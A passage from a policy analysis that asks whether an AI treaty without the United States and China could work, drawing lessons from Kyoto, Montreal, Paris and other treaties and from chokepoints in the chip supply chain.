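The exemption of developing countries helped keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, months before the final negotiations, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

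Kyoto's coverage therefore depends on whether one counts all its parties or only those with binding emissions targets. The shares below are calculated from EDGAR's 2005 figures for the states that eventually joined.

| Group of states | Share of world emissions in 2005 |
|---|---|
| All parties | 76% |
| Parties with an emission limit | 29% |
| Parties with a limit, without eleven ex-communist countries that had large surpluses | 20% |

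Those eleven countries had limits based on what they emitted around 1990, before much of their heavy industry collapsed. According to Barrett's figures, Russia's emissions in 2005 were 29% below their base-year level and Ukraine's were 55% below, although both countries only had to avoid exceeding that level. They could sell their unused allowances to other parties, and a country that bought them could meet its limit without anyone emitting less.

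If the United States had ratified, the protocol's limits would have applied to 49% of world emissions instead of 29%. Its refusal also weakened the limits on other members. As Barrett describes, Canada and Japan worried about competing with unregulated American companies, and they ratified only after winning generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed, which reduced the cuts they had to make.

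Even a legal limit did not guarantee a cut in emissions. Canada had promised to reduce its emissions to 6% below their base-year level, but by 2005 they were 25% above it, and the government had given up on the target. Canada later left the Kyoto Protocol.

Coverage fell further in the second commitment period, from 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand did not take new targets, leaving the European Union, Australia and a few other countries with targets. Together they produced about 12% of the world's carbon dioxide in 2015. Too few governments ratified the new targets in time, so the targets took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

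Like the Kyoto Protocol, an AI treaty could easily have members with no binding limits. If every country except the United States joined, the parties would have 28% of the AI compute supplied since 2022. But if China joined without binding limits, as it did under Kyoto, the treaty would restrict only 18%. Supporters could truthfully announce that one of the two leading AI powers had joined, even though Chinese developers could carry on as before.

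### What Kyoto changed, and how much leaked

As with cluster munitions, states chose whether to accept a limit, and those that already expected their emissions to fall had less reason to refuse. Simply comparing states that accepted limits with those that did not would therefore overstate Kyoto's effect on emissions.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, studied 40 countries that produced more than 80% of the world's emissions. They compared each country's average emissions in 1997–2000 with its average in 2004–07. Emissions per person grew by 4% in countries with Kyoto limits and by 20% in countries without them.

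To correct for self-selection, they needed something that predicted which countries accepted limits but had no direct effect on emissions. They used membership of the International Criminal Court, reasoning that governments that like multilateral treaties tend to join both the court and Kyoto. With this correction, they estimated that Kyoto reduced domestic emissions to about 7% below what they would otherwise have been.

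The same study found no reduction in those countries' carbon footprints, meaning the emissions caused by everything their residents consume, including imports. Their net carbon imports rose by about 17 percentage points relative to domestic emissions. On this evidence, leakage cancelled the whole benefit, because committed countries made fewer carbon-intensive goods and imported more.

There are good reasons to doubt that leakage was so complete. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, as most countries were ratifying Kyoto, and its exports grew enormously. Aichele and Felbermayr reran the analysis without China and still found no fall in footprints. But excluding China does not remove its influence, because its rise changed what European factories made and what Mexican ones could sell. The data also stop in 2007, a year before Kyoto's limits began to apply, so the study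 measures the policies that governments adopted in preparation.

A second study by Aichele and Felbermayr, of trade between pairs of countries, found a smaller effect. Kyoto commitments raised the carbon in imports from countries without commitments by about 8%, and the emissions per unit of those imports by about 3%. According to the economics site VoxEU, France's and Britain's carbon imports in 2005 were about 35% of their domestic emissions, and Kyoto countries as a whole got about 40% of their imported carbon from countries outside the scheme. For a country with those proportions, an 8% increase would add carbon equal to about 1% of domestic emissions, compared with a domestic saving of 7%. That would mean leakage of roughly 15%, or somewhat more if the 35% leaves out carbon that the country re-exported.

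Economic models that Aichele and Felbermayr cite mostly predict similar leakage, from 15% with a low carbon tax to over 25% with a high one, although one model predicts more than 100% in an extreme scenario. Research on the European Union's emissions trading system, which makes companies hold a permit for each tonne they emit, has often found no leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence of it in trade data. Permits were cheap in those years and many factories got them free, so the study does not rule out leakage under stricter rules.

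Countries with limits produced about 28% of world emissions when Kyoto took effect (Australia joined later). Under the formula for a treaty's total effect, a 7% cut by all of them would have reduced world emissions by 2% without leakage, by 1.5% with 25% leakage, and not at all if Aichele and Felbermayr's first study is right. A 2% reduction would have offset about eight months' growth in world emissions at the time.

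Later emissions also depended on many things besides treaty obligations. The United States never accepted Kyoto's limit, but its emissions fell by 21% between 2005 and 2024, partly because cheap natural gas replaced coal. Canada accepted a limit, and its emissions fell by less than 1%.

### Why large coalitions tend to change little

Before governments negotiated Kyoto, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) modelled treaties between states that no world government can force to comply. Such an agreement lasts only if each member does better inside than outside. The models suggested that these agreements can achieve little when many countries share the problem. A large coalition can form, but mainly when cooperation offers little more than each country acting alone.

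Suppose there are 100 identical states, and each can make one cut in emissions at a cost of $100 million. Every cut benefits all 100 states equally, including those that do nothing. The members of a treaty make their cuts only if each cut benefits them as a group by more than it costs.

First suppose that each cut is worth $40 million to every state and costs the state that makes it $100 million. Two members would gain only $80 million between them from each cut, so they would not make any. Three members would gain $120 million from each cut, and each would end up $20 million ahead. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop cutting. But a fourth state gains $120 million by staying out and only $60 million by joining, so the treaty stops at three members.

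If each cut is worth only $1.1 million to each state, a group needs 91 members before it gains from a cut, so 91 states join.

| Benefit of one cut to each state | Members | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all 100 cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 3 | $11.7 billion | $390 billion |
| $1.1 million | 91 | $0.9 billion | $1 billion |

The treaty with three members produces more than ten times the benefit of the treaty with 91, even though the larger treaty looks much more successful. When cooperation could achieve a great deal, almost every country waits for others to act.

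Real states differ in size, and some cut emissions out of principle or to please voters, so nobody should expect a treaty with exactly three members. The general pattern still fits climate diplomacy quite well. In 2008 only four states were outside the UN's 1992 climate convention, and Barrett observed that compliance with it was perfect because it required no cuts. European governments proposed a carbon tax in 1992 and a 15% emissions cut before Kyoto, both conditional on similar action by other rich countries. The others refused each time, and Europe dropped the tax and settled for an 8% cut.

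Broad membership is weak evidence that an AI treaty would achieve much, because governments without frontier developers could accept strict rules on frontier training while giving up almost nothing.

### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 brought in both the United States and China by letting each country choose its own target. A party must submit a target, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years, but it has no legal duty to meet its targets. This avoided the dispute over exemptions that had divided the two states under Kyoto, and both joined in 2016.

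The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined three months later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he also announced that the United States would leave the underlying 1992 convention. The agreement required very little of the United States, but US membership still did not survive a change of government. The remaining parties produce about four-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

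China stayed in the Paris Agreement after the United States withdrew. In September 2025 it promised for the first time to reduce its total greenhouse gas emissions, by 7 to 10% from their peak by 2035. The target is modest, but the outcome is better than in nuclear arms control, where the United States let limits on its own arsenal lapse partly because China had none.

China's choice probably owes more to industrial strategy than to the treaty. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that China accounts for half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles now avoid worldwide, and it expects China's emissions to fall by 0.9% this year. China sells much of the equipment that other countries need to cut their emissions, so it gains from a treaty that encourages those cuts. A Chinese AI company has no such reason to welcome a limit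 on training.

### Trade restrictions under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best counterexample to Barrett's pessimism. It restricted and later phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Every UN member state has joined it, and parties have eliminated nearly all CFC production.

The treaty made it costly to stay out. Its parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They had to stop exporting CFCs to non-parties as well. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it followed the treaty's rules.

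In the numerical example, when each cut is worth $40 million, a state always does $60 million better outside the treaty than inside. A trade penalty can change that. Suppose every member stops buying certain goods from outsiders, and each lost market costs an outsider $1 million. With three members, the penalty is only $3 million, which is too small to persuade anyone to join. Once 61 states have joined, the penalty exceeds the $60 million gained by staying out, so all the others join.

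When the Montreal Protocol took effect, it had more than enough members for its trade restrictions to work. It could enter into force only after states with at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. The United States, one of the largest producers, had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 and pressed for an agreement, and its Senate approved the protocol 83–0. The restrictions then put pressure on smaller producers and developing countries. Money also helped, since China and India joined only after richer parties agreed in 1990 to pay for developing countries to switch to substitutes.

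Trade threats have also succeeded against the United States. After it imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against it and allowed the European Union (EU) to retaliate. Barrett recounts that the EU chose politically sensitive targets, including citrus fruit from Florida, which had decided the previous presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the retaliation was due to begin. But the United States belonged to the WTO and had already accepted its rules on retaliation, which gave other members a legal advantage that parties to a new AI treaty would lack.

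Trade measures are harder to design for carbon than for CFCs, because almost every product takes energy to make. Two identical steel beams can have very different emissions depending on where their makers got electricity. In 2026 the European Union nevertheless began to apply a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods. A comparable rule for AI would restrict access to members' markets, and its influence on American and Chinese companies would depend on how much they earn there.

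### What carries over to AI

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so even a partial cut helps. If Europe emits less and emissions elsewhere don't rise by as much, the world warms slightly less, even if the United States and China do nothing. Kyoto's critics could reasonably call a 2% cut inadequate, but the parties had substantial emissions to reduce, so they could make some difference. States that do almost no frontier AI training cannot make a comparable contribution by limiting that training.

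Leakage, the shift of restricted activity to countries a treaty does not bind, is a smaller problem for an AI treaty without the United States and China than it was for Kyoto. European steelmakers could lose orders to China under Kyoto, but a country with no frontier laboratory has no frontier training to drive abroad.

The exceptions to the concentration of frontier AI in the United States and China are Google DeepMind's work in London and the data centres in Southeast Asia that Chinese companies rent. Leakage to countries outside an agreement could be faster in AI than in heavy industry, because moving steel production requires a new plant and takes years, whereas a company with spare chips in another country can move its next training run there at short notice.

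Climate policy has also had a good influence on outsiders. Germany and other European countries generously subsidized solar panels when they were still expensive, which gave manufacturers, increasingly Chinese ones, a reason to expand and cut costs. Countries that had accepted no limits later bought the cheaper panels for their own benefit. Governments behind the frontier could similarly pay for better ways to test AI models, but American and Chinese developers would voluntarily adopt these methods only if they were cheap or made the developers' products easier to sell.

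## Whether concentration or something else sets AI apart

The four older cases differ in more than how many states carried out the regulated activity. The table lists the main differences alongside the figures for AI. Coverage is how much of the regulated activity a treaty covered, or would cover, when the leading powers stay out or, as under Kyoto, accept no limit.

| Activity | Top-two share | Effective number of states | Coverage without the leading powers | Value to its holders | Where the harm falls | Result |
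|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines (stockpiles, 1999) | 74% | 3.4 | about 10% | Modest, except in a land war | On mined land, much of it in countries that joined | Land cleared and stocks destroyed; American restraint faded after 2022 |
| Cluster munitions (stockpiles, 2000s) | unknown | unknown | under 20% | Modest, except in a land war | Wherever armies fire them | Parties destroyed their stocks; outsiders still use them |
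| Nuclear warheads (2026) | 83% | 2.8 | 0% | Very high | Anywhere, in parties or not | No measurable effect on arsenals |
| Carbon dioxide emissions (2005) | 40% | 11 | 29% | High | Everywhere, whoever emits | A cut of 2% at most |
| Frontier AI (compute supplied, 2022 to mid-2026) | 82% | 1.8–1.9 | 18%, but almost no frontier training | High | Depends on the harm | No treaty yet |

Concentration does not fully explain how these treaties fared. For both landmines and nuclear weapons, states outside the ban had most of the stock, but the mine ban did some good and the nuclear ban has left arsenals as they were. Kyoto regulated by far the most scattered activity and achieved only a small cut in emissions. Four cases are too few to show which feature made the difference, especially since mines and warheads also differ in their value and in where they do harm.

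Some writers think AI is less concentrated than nuclear weapons. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir argues that a warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, while the data, algorithms, compute and talent behind AI are "distributed across the global economy". This is true of published methods and partly true of researchers, but wrong about compute. His main example is the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which was producing advanced chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American export controls. That shifted capability from the United States to China without changing their combined share.

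### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose that fifty states each did 2% of the world's frontier training and three of them refused to join a treaty, so that it covered 94% of the activity. If developers in each state had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, the yearly risk would be 4.9% without the treaty. If the treaty removed the danger in all 47 member states, the risk would fall to 0.3%, which would be a great success.

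But states that refuse safety rules are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose the three outsiders each had reckless developers and a 5% chance per year of causing the catastrophe. The yearly risk would then be about 18% without the treaty and 14% with it. The treaty would cover 94% of the training but remove only about a fifth of the yearly risk, and even with the treaty, a catastrophe within five years would be more likely than not. A treaty can therefore fail even when AI development is not concentrated, if one careless developer can harm everybody.

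If only two states had ever made landmines, and both had rejected the ban, the treaty would not have closed any factories, and the two producers could have kept supplying armies and rebels elsewhere. The countries that joined could still have forbidden their own soldiers to lay mines, refused to buy any, and cleared the mines from their land. Clearing mines does not depend on who made them, so a good part of the treaty's benefit would have survived.

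If frontier AI stayed in the United States and China but earned little money and gave armies little advantage, concentration would make a campaign against it easier. Campaigners would have only a handful of companies to persuade, and each would lose little by giving in, so stigma might well be enough. Human reproductive cloning is fairly close to this case. Few laboratories could attempt it, no army or large industry wants it, and nobody is known to have cloned a person, although the United States has no federal law against it. Technical difficulty has probably helped prevent it too.

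Value also helps explain why the Montreal Protocol did so much better than Kyoto. Barrett attributes the difference largely to Montreal's trade restrictions. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett's book on international cooperation, argues that this explanation is incomplete because CFCs had fairly cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. Governments could give up CFCs without giving up refrigerators, whereas a developer that stops training frontier models has no comparable substitute to sell.

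### Total effort, the weakest participant and the single best effort

A global public good is a benefit that no country can be shut out of and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts such goods by whether the result depends on the total effort of all countries, the effort of the weakest participant, or the single best effort.

Suppose ten countries each put in 2 units of effort, and nine of them raise that to 8 under a treaty. Total effort rises from 20 to 74, and the best single effort rises from 2 to 8. But the weakest effort is still 2, so the nine countries have gained nothing if the outcome depends on the weakest effort.

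Limiting climate change depends on total effort. Developing a vaccine depends on the single best effort; the polio vaccines, for example, came from research in the United States, and the whole world uses them. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest participant, because one infected country can reinfect the rest. Barrett argues in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that a treaty can help when total effort matters, but may be the wrong tool when everyone has to take part.

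Governments have nevertheless solved one problem of that kind, smallpox, which killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967. Other countries spent about $100 million helping infected countries eradicate it, and the world has since saved an estimated $1.35 billion a year, in the prices of the time. Donors gave the aid grudgingly, and the programme nearly failed. But the last infected countries wanted to be rid of the disease, and some lacked only the means. The weakest participant in frontier AI would be a rich company, or a government behind it, that expected to gain by carrying on, and other countries cannot fix that with aid.

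Unlike a vaccine programme, a limit on training requires states to refrain from something. Barrett's book covers such agreements in a separate chapter on mutual restraint. His classification is still useful for them, because a limit can fail because the total amount of forbidden activity is too high or because of a single violator.

### Which AI harms depend on the two states

Some harms from AI occur in the country where people use it. A recruiter's software may reject qualified women, or a hospital's system may miss tumours. That country's government can regulate the recruiter and the hospital wherever a company trained the model, and its own people benefit. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that many immediate safety problems first appear locally, and that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food began within countries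 before they became international.

For harms from local use of AI, participation by states without frontier laboratories matters as much as it did for clearing mines, and its benefits would remain even if the United States and China stayed out. However, a government can regulate local use on its own, which weakens the case for a treaty. A treaty would mostly help by sharing the cost of testing, which many governments lack the money or staff to do themselves.

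Misuse of widely available models is a more mixed case. Reducing online fraud depends on total effort, since each gang that the police break up means fewer victims, even if others carry on elsewhere. A treaty among many states would help roughly in proportion to the number of criminals it reached. Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism, by contrast, as a weakest-link good, because an engineered pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. He expects governments in that position to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

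States without frontier laboratories matter because someone with an open-weight model could prepare an attack in almost any of them. Their participation still leaves two gaps, since a terrorist can work from a country that has not joined, and an American or Chinese developer decides whether to publish the model.

Loss of control over a frontier system is the harm that best fits the objection. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 warned that it could be catastrophic for all of humanity, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) ranks loss of control as potentially far worse than the two other dangers an AI race poses for the United States, losing the race and provoking a war that might turn nuclear.

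This harm depends on the least careful developer among those able to build such a system. Nearly all of those developers are in the United States and China, so a treaty among only the other countries would not make the least careful one more careful. The main exception is Google DeepMind's work in London. If the dangerous level of capability is fixed, more states will matter later as their developers reach it.

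Concentration makes this problem easier to solve if the two states are willing. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this, making the United States and China the first members of its governing council and favouring a small number of decision-makers. It also provides for checks that nobody else is advancing towards superintelligence, so it does not depend on two signatures being enough for ever.

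A method for keeping powerful systems under control would be a single-best-effort good, because one country could discover it and every country could use it. Blomquist and colleagues note that a great power may gain enough from safety to fund such work alone. But safety research often makes models more capable as well, which gives governments a reason to keep the results secret. Even a published method protects nobody until the developers of frontier systems adopt it, just as polio still exists although vaccines have been available since the 1950s.

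### Whether stigma could reach AI developers

A treaty that the United States and China did not join could still affect the risk of losing control of AI if it changed what developers in those countries do. Stigma might influence these developers because they are few, publicly known, and dependent on scarce researchers who can easily find other work. They also have customers in most countries, unlike the makers of nuclear missiles.

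Campaigners would also have respectable allies from the start, including some inside the industry. Amir notes that Anthropic has argued for mechanisms, agreed in advance, to slow or halt development when systems cross certain thresholds. Pope Leo XIV devoted part of his first encyclical to AI's threat to human dignity.

If stigma ever led the American government to act, a single order could have effects worldwide because frontier AI is so concentrated. According to Amir, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone.

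The reasons against are stronger at present. American restraint on landmines ended when the weapon became useful, and AI already has great commercial and military value. AI is the whole business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas cluster munitions were only part of Textron's. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home. Chatham House also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

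Campaigners would also find it harder to say exactly which AI development is disreputable. Anyone can recognise a landmine, and landmine victims could testify before parliaments. Outsiders cannot tell a careful training run from a reckless one, and the worst harm that critics fear has not happened yet. A serious accident could change this quickly, but campaigners cannot plan for one.

In the United States, restraint also carries a stigma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how the idea of an inevitable race has taken hold, and quotes the political scientist Graham Allison's assurance that the United States "can compete—and win". People who think this way see a company that slows down as letting its country down. China's government is even harder to influence, because journalists, charities and legislators have much less freedom to press it than they would in a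 democracy.

Stigma is more likely to work against narrow practices that are easy to give up, such as hiding a serious incident. Amir recommends rules that benefit whoever adopts them, whatever rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force. His example is doubtful, because an army that waits for human authorisation may lose to one that doesn't. And if a rule did benefit every state regardless of what others did, most would follow it without a treaty or fear of disgrace.

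### Other agreements made without the United States

The usual precedents are a biased sample, because people remember the treaties that went ahead. Caroline Fehl's *Living with a Reluctant Hegemon* (2011) also includes some that did not, comparing European responses to American opposition over landmines, the International Criminal Court, the Kyoto Protocol, small arms, and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. European governments went ahead without the United States on the first three. On small arms, they settled in 2001 for a programme that is not legally binding. The plan for biological inspections collapsed the same year after the United States rejected it.

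Concentration does not explain this pattern. Many countries make small arms, so a treaty without the United States could have covered much of the activity, but the Europeans gave way. Yet they persisted with the Kyoto Protocol even though the United States was then the largest emitter. Fehl argues that neither the balance of power nor calculations of benefit fully explains their choices, and that ideas about how rules should be made also constrained them.

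The proposed biological weapons inspections may be the closest of the five cases to AI. They would have opened laboratories with legitimate civilian uses to outsiders, and the American government objected that this would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. Chatham House attributes a similar objection to China today. Anyone who cites the mine ban as evidence for an AI treaty should also accept the failed inspection plan as evidence against one.

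*Cooperating without America* (Brem and Stiles, 2008) collects six cases of agreements that went forward despite American opposition. Four overlap with Fehl's, and the other two are a ban on child soldiers and the Cartagena Protocol, which governs trade in living genetically modified organisms. The United States eventually joined the child soldiers agreement in 2002. The final text still let states recruit volunteers under 18, so joining placed little burden on the American army.

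The Cartagena Protocol shows what a treaty can do when the activity it covers is about as concentrated as AI. When governments adopted it in 2000, the United States grew roughly two-thirds of the world's genetically modified crops and Argentina grew most of the rest. Neither has ratified it. The protocol has given many importing countries a legal basis for demanding information about genetically modified organisms and refusing them. The parties gained some control over what entered their own territory but very little over cultivation in the United States, where farmers went on planting more of the crops.

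### A version of premise 1 that fits the cases

As first stated, premise 1 held that the earlier treaties achieved something because much of the regulated activity lay with states willing to join. A version that fits the evidence would be:

**Treaties without the leading powers reduced harm to the extent that their parties controlled something the harm depended on. They changed what outsiders did mainly when the outsiders had little to lose.**

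The parties to the mine ban controlled much of the mined land, and Kyoto's parties controlled part of the world's emissions. The parties to the nuclear ban controlled nothing that nuclear war depends on, and they were asking the nuclear powers to give up weapons those powers consider essential. States without frontier AI developers are in the position of the mined countries when harm comes from the local use of AI. For loss of control over AI, they are close to the position of the states that banned nuclear weapons, unless they control something that frontier developers need.

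## What other states control

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them, using Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. Most of the memory attached to them is South Korean. American and Chinese developers also sell their models around the world. A treaty without the United States and China could therefore include countries that frontier developers depend on for supplies and customers, even if none of those countries trained a frontier model.

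Premise 3 claims that a treaty constrains mainly what its parties do. The main challenge to it is that a treaty without the United States and China would cover very little frontier training, so almost all its effect on training would have to come from what its parties sell to frontier developers and buy from them.

### Along the supply chain

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The finest circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses ASML's machines to make nearly all leading AI processors. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep up with it.

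The table lists these and other chokepoints (supply-chain steps that only a few firms or states can perform), along with hosted data centres and the European market. The shares for chips, memory and materials are industry estimates, mostly from 2025 or slightly earlier, and the timings are rough.

| Input or market | Share | Who could withhold it | When it would bite | Main cost to that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
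| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | Netherlands | One to three years for new machines, months for servicing | Sales of one of Europe's most valuable companies |
| Most advanced chips | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan | A few months | Most of TSMC's revenue, and perhaps American military protection |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, about 80% | South Korea | A few months | Part of the country's largest export |
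| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on wafers | Japanese companies, about 90% | Japan | Weeks to months, as stocks run out | Customers who switch suppliers for good |
| Silicon wafers | Japanese companies, about half | Japan | Months | The same |
| Hosted data centres | 10–18% of AI compute | Host governments | Days | Foreign investment |
| European customers | 29% of the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent, including the Middle East and Africa | European Union | At once | Access to the best models |

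ASML has a complete monopoly, but a ban on selling new machines would work slowly because TSMC would keep using the ones it has. Refusing to service those machines would work much faster. Either measure would be very blunt, since the same factories make chips for phones and cars, including European ones. Taiwan and South Korea could be more selective, because TSMC knows which customer ordered each design and almost all high-bandwidth memory goes into AI chips.

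Taiwan's control over advanced chips and South Korea's control over high-bandwidth memory are both weakening. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, and the American company Micron makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that doesn't come from South Korea. But Micron still does much of this work in Taiwan and Japan, whose governments could interrupt it.

Using a chokepoint also gives customers a reason to look for alternatives. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed. The factories kept running. South Korea found other suppliers and subsidised domestic ones, and some Japanese companies lost business. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

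States can exert pressure most quickly through the data centres they host, but those in Southeast Asia matter mainly to Chinese companies, which the American export rule issued in November may push out anyway. In Europe, most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so its 29% figure is only a rough guide to what an AI developer would lose by leaving.

### How far a cut-off would slow training

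Chips already in data centres would keep working if the supply of new ones were cut off. If the American stock would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, a complete cut-off would leave the country with 40% of the chips it would have had after one year, and 16% after two.

Developers could partly offset a cut-off by taking over chips that now select advertisements or do other work. The five leading American developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so with enough money they could perhaps double what they have, but that would sustain the recent growth of the largest training runs for only about six months. A cut-off would therefore slow frontier development considerably within a year or two, but developers could still train models as large as today's.

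China's experience gives some idea of the effect of export restrictions. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to the country since 2022. On most estimates, China has at most about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its best models match American models' test scores about six and a half months later.

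The comparison with the controls on China may make a cut-off look weaker than it would be. Besides smuggling and renting chips, Chinese companies may have learned from stronger American models, whereas American developers would have no better models to copy. But the American government backed the controls on China, while a coalition of middle powers would have to enforce its own against American opposition.

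### A plan for a coalition of middle powers

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a six-step plan for a treaty that uses this leverage. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

1. Member states accept a ban on dangerous AI research, with inspections to verify it.
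2. The treaty takes effect once its signatories have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.
3. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
4. If an outsider crosses a line agreed in advance, all members raise the pressure together. They begin with tighter export controls and move through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation.
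5. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
6. As membership grows, staying out becomes more costly. Each superpower can then badly weaken its rival by joining, so both eventually do.

The third step resembles the trade restrictions of the Montreal Protocol. For inspections, the middle-power plan suggests borrowing from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under that draft's first article, parties would also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent such development in non-party states. But the draft centres on a coalition led by the United States and China, and the middle-power plan has to work without them.

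The plan assumes that both superpowers value trade with the coalition more than the chance of winning the race, though not that either will cooperate at the start. The paper concedes that this assumption about trade could stop being true as AI takes over AI research, because a government that expected a decisive and permanent advantage might accept enormous temporary losses. If the paper is right about how much the winner would gain, economic pressure is least likely to work when the danger is greatest. The paper therefore proposes starting early, but governments are also least likely to risk an embargo while the danger still looks remote.

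On 2025 figures, the European Union and India alone would meet both of the plan's conditions for taking effect, with about 21% of the world's GDP and 23% of its people. That coalition would include ASML but not TSMC, the South Korean memory makers or Japan's materials companies. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together have far more power over the chip supply, but only about 7% of the world's GDP and under 3% of its population. A threshold based on control of particular inputs would suit the plan better.

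Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not easily become a party to a treaty. It also relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, so TSMC's customers have little reason to fear that Taiwan would join an embargo against the United States.

The self-defence clause would probably put off more governments than it attracted. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. A military threat from middle powers against two nuclear-armed states would also be hard to believe.

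### Why suppliers would hesitate

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Those rules let the United States forbid sales to other countries, but they do not let it force a Dutch company to sell to an American one. ASML's dependence on American parts is a bigger obstacle to the Netherlands cutting off American customers. The company makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the United States could respond by leaving it unable to build those machines for anyone.

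Washington could also retaliate before most of the chokepoints took effect. Brookings expects that even a much milder middle-power effort could lead Washington to impose licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms for cloud services and tariffs on semiconductors, and to apply pressure through security ties. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend its most capable models specifically targeted foreign nationals. A government that blocked exports of memory chips could lose access to the best American models long before American developers ran short of memory.

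National AI projects are exposed in the same way. Noetra, a Japanese effort to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that access to advanced AI for countries like Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing" (Associated Press, *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn*, 2026).

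The Netherlands has already seen how quickly a larger state can respond. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European and Japanese carmakers were soon warning of shortages. Although Nexperia's chips are cheap and basic, losing them was enough to make the Dutch government suspend its order on 19 November.

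China already cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so an embargo that treated both superpowers alike would mainly hurt the United States. The American government would see the embargo as help for China, whatever the participating states intended.

Brookings argues that middle powers should never use their positions in the supply chain to apply pressure, because doing so would invite a confrontation. It would rather both sides showed restraint because they recognise that they depend on each other. Forethought also thinks that physical industries such as semiconductors can give middle powers leverage, and advises them against trying to build their own frontier AI. Neither position requires an embargo, and this kind of restraint protects the suppliers' access to AI more than it limits how anyone trains it.

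### Pax Silica

The United States has begun to organise the suppliers. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain. By June 2026 the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea among the members, so the group now includes every chokepoint in the chip supply chain.

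Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state who runs the initiative, said at the Hudson Institute that winning the AI race required making American-led systems the global default. He said secure supply chains were also part of the race.

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

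The State Department's text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers the goods, materials, knowledge and means of production that AI supply chains need. The signatories declare that protecting these from theft and from "hostile actors" is "a shared endeavor". They also stress the importance of coordinating against "economic coercion, supply chain disruptions, and non-market policies and practices". An embargo on chips for American developers would be hard to reconcile with that statement.

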